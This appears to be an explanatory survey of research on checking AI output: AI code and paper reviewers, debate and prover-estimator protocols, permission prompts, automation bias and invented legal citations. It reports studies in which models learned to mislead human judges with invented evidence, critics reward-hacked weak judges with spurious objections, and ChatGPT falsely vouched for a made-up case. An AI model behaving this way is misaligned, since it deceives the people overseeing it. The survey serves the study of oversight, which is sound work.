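Every reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at high effort, but review still has some value. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stronger ones, so 83.3% are correct without any review. Of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort, about 90.9% would be correct.

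Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort, but only one more at high effort than at medium. Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model, kept improving at high effort, where it caught 27 wrong patches. Opus at medium effort caught 29, but cost about twelve times as much. The study was too small to show whether the two are equally good.

These results also show how raising a model's effort compares with adding a second model. Suppose a team already uses Opus at medium effort. Raising the effort to high adds about $0.026 per review and catches one more wrong patch. Adding a Haiku review at high effort costs $0.008 and catches five that Opus missed, if the team rejects any patch that either model rejects. The team could also reject up to four more correct patches. Two of Haiku's 90 verdicts were unreadable and counted as rejections, so part of the gain may be luck.

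Even so, the pair would catch only 34 of the 55 wrong patches. If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have accepted about 24% of the wrong patches. They both accepted 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between their misses. Both models come from the same company and generation, so a less closely related pair might share fewer misses.

It is less clear how many of the accepted patches were really wrong, because the stronger tests come from the official fix and may check for behaviour that was not in the original problem report. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 patches, and did not require it for 32. Of those six, Opus accepted one at medium effort and one at high. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect and passed the patch anyway, so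 a person who read only the verdicts would have missed the warning.

Remembering the official fix didn't seem to help either. Django is public, and Opus could often reproduce a fix from the problem report alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 27% when it could recall only part. It may have compared a patch with the fix it remembered and overlooked small differences. Harder problems might also explain the pattern.

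Shen and colleagues disclose that Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses AI to review code, and paid for the experiments, and that Zhang is affiliated with the same company. They registered their plan for Opus in advance, but not their plans for the other two models. After the reviews were finished, AI agents helped recheck all 90 labels. The recheck changed 11 labels, but the main conclusions about effort were the same with the original ones. AI models alone judged the reasons given in the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper.

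### Reviews of scientific papers

A scientific paper has no test suite, so researchers have to ask experts whether a reviewer's criticisms are good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and the rest from three AI models. The AI reviewers saw the originally submitted version of each paper, along with any code and supplementary files.

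The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
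| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Part of this advantage may come from the study's design, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms. Human reviews averaged nearly nine, including typos and other small points. A human asked for only the five most important problems might have scored higher too.

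No human had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and most of those were correct. The scientists were impressed that the models read the submitted source code. One scientist admitted to rarely doing so because it takes so long. In one paper, reading the code revealed that the algorithm did not match the published equations.

The AI reviewers also made errors that an expert would have avoided. The most common complaint was that they didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing all the details of its analysis, although experiments at CERN normally keep these internal. In other cases, the AI reviewers claimed that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air quality had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper described its correction for that bias over several lines.

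The AI reviewers' judgements were also correlated here. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and found that 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the specific criticisms that the humans had made. A journal would lose little variety by replacing one of three referees with an AI, but a lot by replacing all three.

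The researchers used GPT-5.4 to identify which criticisms overlapped, because there were 65,704 pairs to compare. Its answers matched people's on 92.7% of a sample of 164 pairs, and the researchers adjusted the results for its errors. The scientists gave the same rating of importance in only 60% of cases. Some of the researchers run a free AI reviewing service based on the system they tested.

### Searching for errors in mathematics papers

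An AI reviewer's objection is more useful if the reader can check it. In mathematics, the reviewer can look for a counterexample, a specific case in which a theorem fails. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on the preprint site arXiv and searched for counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified how serious it was.

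| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the wording is wrong but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The drop in major errors is large, although 1.5% of 137 is only two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that authors had started running AI checks before posting their papers, and says many colleagues have told him they do.

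He also mentions a less comforting explanation. More of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that an AI produced. The first explanation implies that the papers have improved, while the second implies only that the model misses more of their errors. Human experts could test which is right by looking for errors in a random sample of the recent papers in which the model found none.

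Gehrunger co-wrote the study and recommends that mathematicians run an AI check before posting, so he has some stake in the result. The percentages cover only the errors that the model reported. A theorem with a broken proof may still be true, in which case it has no counterexample.

### Where a fixed rule does better

Some checks don't need judgement. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies AI agents that change computer network settings. After a change, a program collects observations from the affected routers, and a verifier checks whether they show that the change worked.

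The researchers took six valid files of observations and made four altered copies of each, every one with a single defect:

- an observation from before the latest change
- output from a command that wasn't part of the check
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a summary presented as a router's original output

Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read every file three times. Each time, they accepted all six valid files and all 24 altered ones. A short set of fixed rules accepted all the valid files and rejected all the altered ones.

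The comparison gives the rules an advantage, because the researchers wrote them specifically to catch these four defects. The rules would miss a fifth kind, and larger models might have noticed some of the four. Zhang works at Nokia Bell Labs, whose parent company sells network equipment. But the defects were visible in the files, and repeating the AI review three times added nothing. Comparing two timestamps takes one line of code, which will work just as well however many files it checks.

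In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a change has to pass both the fixed rules and the AI verifier, and the AI's approval can't override a failed rule. The payroll officer could divide the work similarly. A short script can confirm that every employee appears exactly once and that the payslips add up to the total leaving the bank. An AI reviewer can compare the instruction with the company policy and point out ambiguities like the one about holidays, which a script would catch only if somebody had already thought of them.

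## Can a checker judge work beyond their own expertise?

A payroll officer can check that the payslips add up to the right total, even though she could not have written the payroll program. But if one AI system reports that the program breaks tax law and another reports that it doesn't, she can't work out which is right by adding up payslips.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) separates bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort, without reconstructing the work behind it. Suppose an AI system claims that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] with eigenvalue 3, meaning that multiplying the vector by the matrix triples it. The product is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1), or (3, 3), so the claim is right. Somebody who has never studied matrices could do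 this check after a minute's instruction.

Suppose an AI system forecasts the number of fish in a pond. There are 100 fish now, the number has been doubling every year, and the system forecasts 102,400 in ten years. Anyone can confirm that 100 × 2^10 is 102,400, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether the fish will keep doubling or level off as food runs short. Judging that takes knowledge of ponds and growth models. Osano argues that judging such questions takes about as much skill as producing the answer. It often takes more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid making than to spot in someone else's work.

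Some bounded checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 rules out 1.3, for example, but doesn't show that 0.7 is correct. A layperson who runs only checks of this kind can catch blunders but has little reason to accept what passes.

Relying on AI may also erode the competence that unbounded checks require. Osano argues that students learn to judge proofs and models largely by constructing them, so those who hand over that work too early may never become able to check it. The paper cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice sessions than students without the tutor, but worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower exam results. The exam tested solving problems rather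 than checking AI answers, so the experiment supports the argument only indirectly.

Some evidence addresses checking itself, but it is weaker or older. In Fan and Liu's (2026) *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, 313 university students in China reported that it was harder to get better at evaluating AI output than at other AI skills. Osano also cites research from 2003 in which undergraduates judged purported proofs poorly and sometimes relied on format and symbols instead of logic.

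Osano advises delegating only what you can independently verify. Taken strictly, this would rule out most uses of AI by people outside their own field, along with most visits to a doctor. The advice does not address whether the right kind of help could let people check more than they can alone.

### Comparing non-experts with experts

To study this question, researchers need problems whose answers they know and the checker doesn't. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach called sandwiching, for cases where a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to reach the right answers with help from the model but not from the experts, who then grade the results. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts, the method of helping them has worked, and it might still work when a model knows more than any expert.

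Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simple test of whether people can judge work beyond their own expertise in 2022. People answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. They did better than either the assistant alone or they themselves did unaided, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25%. Models can now answer most of these questions, so GPQA no longer measures the limits of AI, but it remains good evidence that half an hour with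 a search engine is not enough for an intelligent outsider to judge specialist work competently.

### Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

The AI system that helps a non-expert may have learned to produce answers that non-experts like. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, the training rewards both.

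In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong outputs before and after RLHF training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, which they could consult. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

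| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A model of people's judgements on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | A model of people's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

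The later attempt at replication failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward model never received the stories. Once they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little and still did not exploit the reward.

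Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. The evaluators in the original experiment did accept more wrong outputs, but the models had often lacked the information to be right. The experiment therefore suggests that a model learns to persuade when it can't find the truth and its reward doesn't depend on the truth. It remains uncertain whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect, and how large that effect is. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

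### How debate is supposed to work

One response is to reward a second AI system for exposing the first one's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each state an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information.
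4. One side's gain is the other's loss.

Debate is mainly meant as a training method. Developers would have both sides play many such games, and users could then ask for an answer without holding a debate.

In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every consideration about both places, because Alice would have used a better objection if she had one. One line of argument between strong opponents is therefore evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play, without understanding their moves.

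This depends on the paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Counting prime numbers shows why that might be true. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. Bob asks her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to the wrong one.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it |
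|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 0 | 1 | 51 is prime, 52 is not |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, then checks one number. Since 51 is 3 × 17, Alice loses. Each split halves the range, so 40 splits would settle a dispute about the first trillion numbers.

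Complexity theory gives a general version of this result. A judge with limited time who works alone can answer only questions in P. If one AI system can offer evidence, the judge can also answer questions in NP, where the answer is "yes" if some piece of evidence x satisfies the judge. If Alice has an opponent, she must find an x that satisfies the judge whatever reply y the opponent gives. Each further turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs reach the same class with a single producer and random questions.

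The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge decides the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues listed several reasons debate might fail with real people. Judges may keep their existing beliefs regardless of the debate, or may be unable to follow unfamiliar concepts. An answer may also rest on many weak pieces of evidence that no single line of argument covers.

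### What happened when researchers tested it

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) included one small experiment, in which a program acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start, so it helps a judge to make each side state its answer before arguing.

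Later experiments used language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Letting human judges question the debaters did not improve their accuracy.

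Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, apart from the deliberate errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises earlier findings that judges agree more with a stronger consultant and are less accurate as a result.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate still did better than consultancy. But when the judge could see all the relevant material, debate did not reliably do better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge had not seen. A payroll officer checking 500 lines of code can see all of it but does not understand it, so the story experiments may overstate how much debate would help her.

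*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge assess a stronger model's solutions. The judge saw both the problem and the solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The problems were programming tasks and grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In one of these, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 percentage points, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

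In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions than before and rejected about as many right ones. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

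A good critic can turn an open-ended check into a limited one, for example by naming an input on which the program fails. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique, which takes less work than a full debate. The pattern may not hold for business advice or research plans, because there were only five pairings, all on problems whose solutions a program can check.

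Tests with people have given smaller gains than the story experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without seeing the sources, and debate helped them more than a single adviser did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as an adviser, and then chose again.

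| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote of several judges, after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by the judges' confidence, after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the roughly nine-point difference in final accuracy.

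Judges were more accurate when their votes were combined than individually, but discussion among them after the debate did not help. Confident judges were also right more often. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28% of judgements met that threshold. An institution could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert.

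Debate did not consistently help AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges on a panel could also persuade each other to abandon correct answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that disagreed with the other two gave in 25.8% of the time when it was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, lone judges gave in more often when they were wrong.

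### Can rhetoric beat the truth?

A debater can win by being right or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories. One AI system accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as needless length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion.

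The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four tricks were similar, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Two design choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict and moved no judge the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or the padding. Debate relies on such replies, so the experiment is a better test of how judges react to unanswered rhetoric than of debate itself. The study also used only four stories.

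Training can strengthen such tricks, because it rewards whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemini model trained to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and did not show them to the judge. When the judge read only the solution, its approval kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had looked for the same effect in human judges.

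The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

This worked only with a limit on critique length. In early runs without one, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the weaker judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues point out that some valid objections need more space. They also describe another 2026 experiment, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A critic can therefore replace false acceptances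 with false rejections unless somebody measures both.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he could always tell which half of the range contained the lie. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a debater may be unable to locate the error in an argument even when both sides know the argument is wrong. They called this problem "obfuscated arguments".

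Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A standard test can quickly show both debaters that the number isn't prime, without revealing a factor. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do. Bob has to challenge one claim and will probably choose a true one. If he chooses the false one, Alice divides that range into ten and he has to guess again.

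A judge could run the primality test instead, but most long arguments have no such shortcut. Alice may not need to plan the deception. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that obfuscated arguments emerged without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments. One earlier remedy was to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form people can check, but this gives up the efficiency of examining only the disputed part.

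Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is right about the direction, her reward is proportional to the size of the error.

In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. This fits his view that the number isn't prime. Alice can't do better than guess. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

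0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. She can gain only if she knows more than Bob about which claim is false, and then the argument would no longer be obfuscated. The general theorem shows that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot reliably beat.

This makes things harder for honest provers, because Bob can now cast doubt on a correct argument by giving slightly low estimates for many claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each supporting claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

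In their example of a stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most did. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. By contrast, a proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the result.

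The guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three levels of claims below the original question, the guarantee is 1/ρ^4, which is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/100,000,000 for the proof. The protocol may therefore reject correct arguments that depend on every step, as many mathematical proofs do. Its protection against dishonest provers doesn't need stability, so it errs towards rejecting correct arguments rather than accepting wrong ones.

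The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim its argument relies on, and that training finds the strategies the theorem describes. The computation Bob needs grows with a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each level. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so "comparable effort" holds only when Alice makes a few claims at each level.

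The original main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors of the paper. The result is purely mathematical and still relies on a person to judge the last and smallest claim correctly.

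## What do people do when they are asked to check?

Debate leaves one small claim for a person to judge, and most other methods also need somebody to read a specification, a warning or a test report. People often give this last step very little attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

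Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. A developer may face hundreds of permission requests in a day but probably far fewer plans, and can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. They worked on code in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

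If the testers approved ordinary commands as often as regular users do, they passed 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. Their approval would then multiply the odds that a command was safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. After 50 requests, the multiplier would be about 1.02, which is hardly better than approving everything.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human approval looking weak. The testers also had little to lose, which gave them less reason to read the command than a developer who might wipe a real company's database, although people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from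 the start.

Regular users often avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them turned off. That may be sensible for somebody working on a disposable copy, but it means nobody reads the commands before they run.

### A company that doubled its output

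In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A merged pull request is a change that has become part of the product's code.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

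| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with a human-written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no second person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

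A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures can't show how many reviewers approved changes without reading them. Some reviewers clearly did more than approve. After the goal was announced, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

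He and colleagues also looked for signs that worse code was getting through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If human reviewers had been catching many serious bugs and nothing had taken their place, reverts should have risen, so this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

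The falling share of reverts is much weaker evidence that the code was right. Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. If a payroll program underpays 12 people by a few dollars and none of them complains, nobody reverts the change. Code that becomes harder to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The number of reverts per developer also rose by a factor of 1.4, and the share fell only because all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

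Even if quality did hold up, the reason is unclear. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors, though in tests such reviewers have accepted many wrong patches. The authors may have checked their own work more carefully, or the human reviews may never have caught many bugs. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending, so other firms may see different results.

Reviewers of open-source software sometimes put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a human reviewer started were 11.8% longer when an AI agent had written the code. Some of the extra messages were wasted effort, as when an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. The study includes only code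 that somebody commented on, so it can't show how often reviewers approved AI-written code without commenting.

### What ordinary users say they do

Most people who use AI outside software development have no formal review process. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. One open question asked whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

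A quarter of the 890 people mentioned comparing the output with other sources, most often search engines and websites. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This catches absurd answers but misses wrong ones that look convincing.

People who didn't check often had a reason. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks. Others wanted to save time, and one wrote that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Several had checked at first and stopped after the answers kept turning out right. A good record is a fair reason to check less, but only while the questions stay similar, because checking 50 recipes teaches someone little about the quality of the system's tax advice.

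These are people's own accounts, given in a survey about AI mistakes, and some may have described what they thought they should do. The survey is over a year old, and three of the five researchers work at Google, which makes AI products.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide clear examples of people skipping a quick check. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Looking up each case in a legal database would have taken a minute or two. The lawyer who did the research instead asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. He later told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine.

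The lawyer asked ChatGPT to check its own citation, but that did not help. His explanation, that he thought he had already looked the cases up, shows why people may skip an easy check.

Work can also go unchecked when more than one person is responsible for it. In a claim against Qatar National Bank that came before the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Each could assume the other had checked the citations.

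The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases worldwide in late 2025, many involving people without a lawyer. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a court dealt with. Nobody has a reliable count of the filings that lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly, so we can't tell from the total how common failures to check are.

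### Automation bias

Hospitals often count on a doctor to catch an AI system's mistakes. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation.

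*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a payroll officer might pay overtime because the program recommended it, even though the timesheet in front of her showed that the employee was on holiday. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The same officer might overlook an employee missing from the payroll because the AI reviewer didn't list the problem.

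*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

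| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, physicians scored about 28 percentage points lower on the cases where the advice was wrong.

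The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may reflect help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that helps separate the two. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

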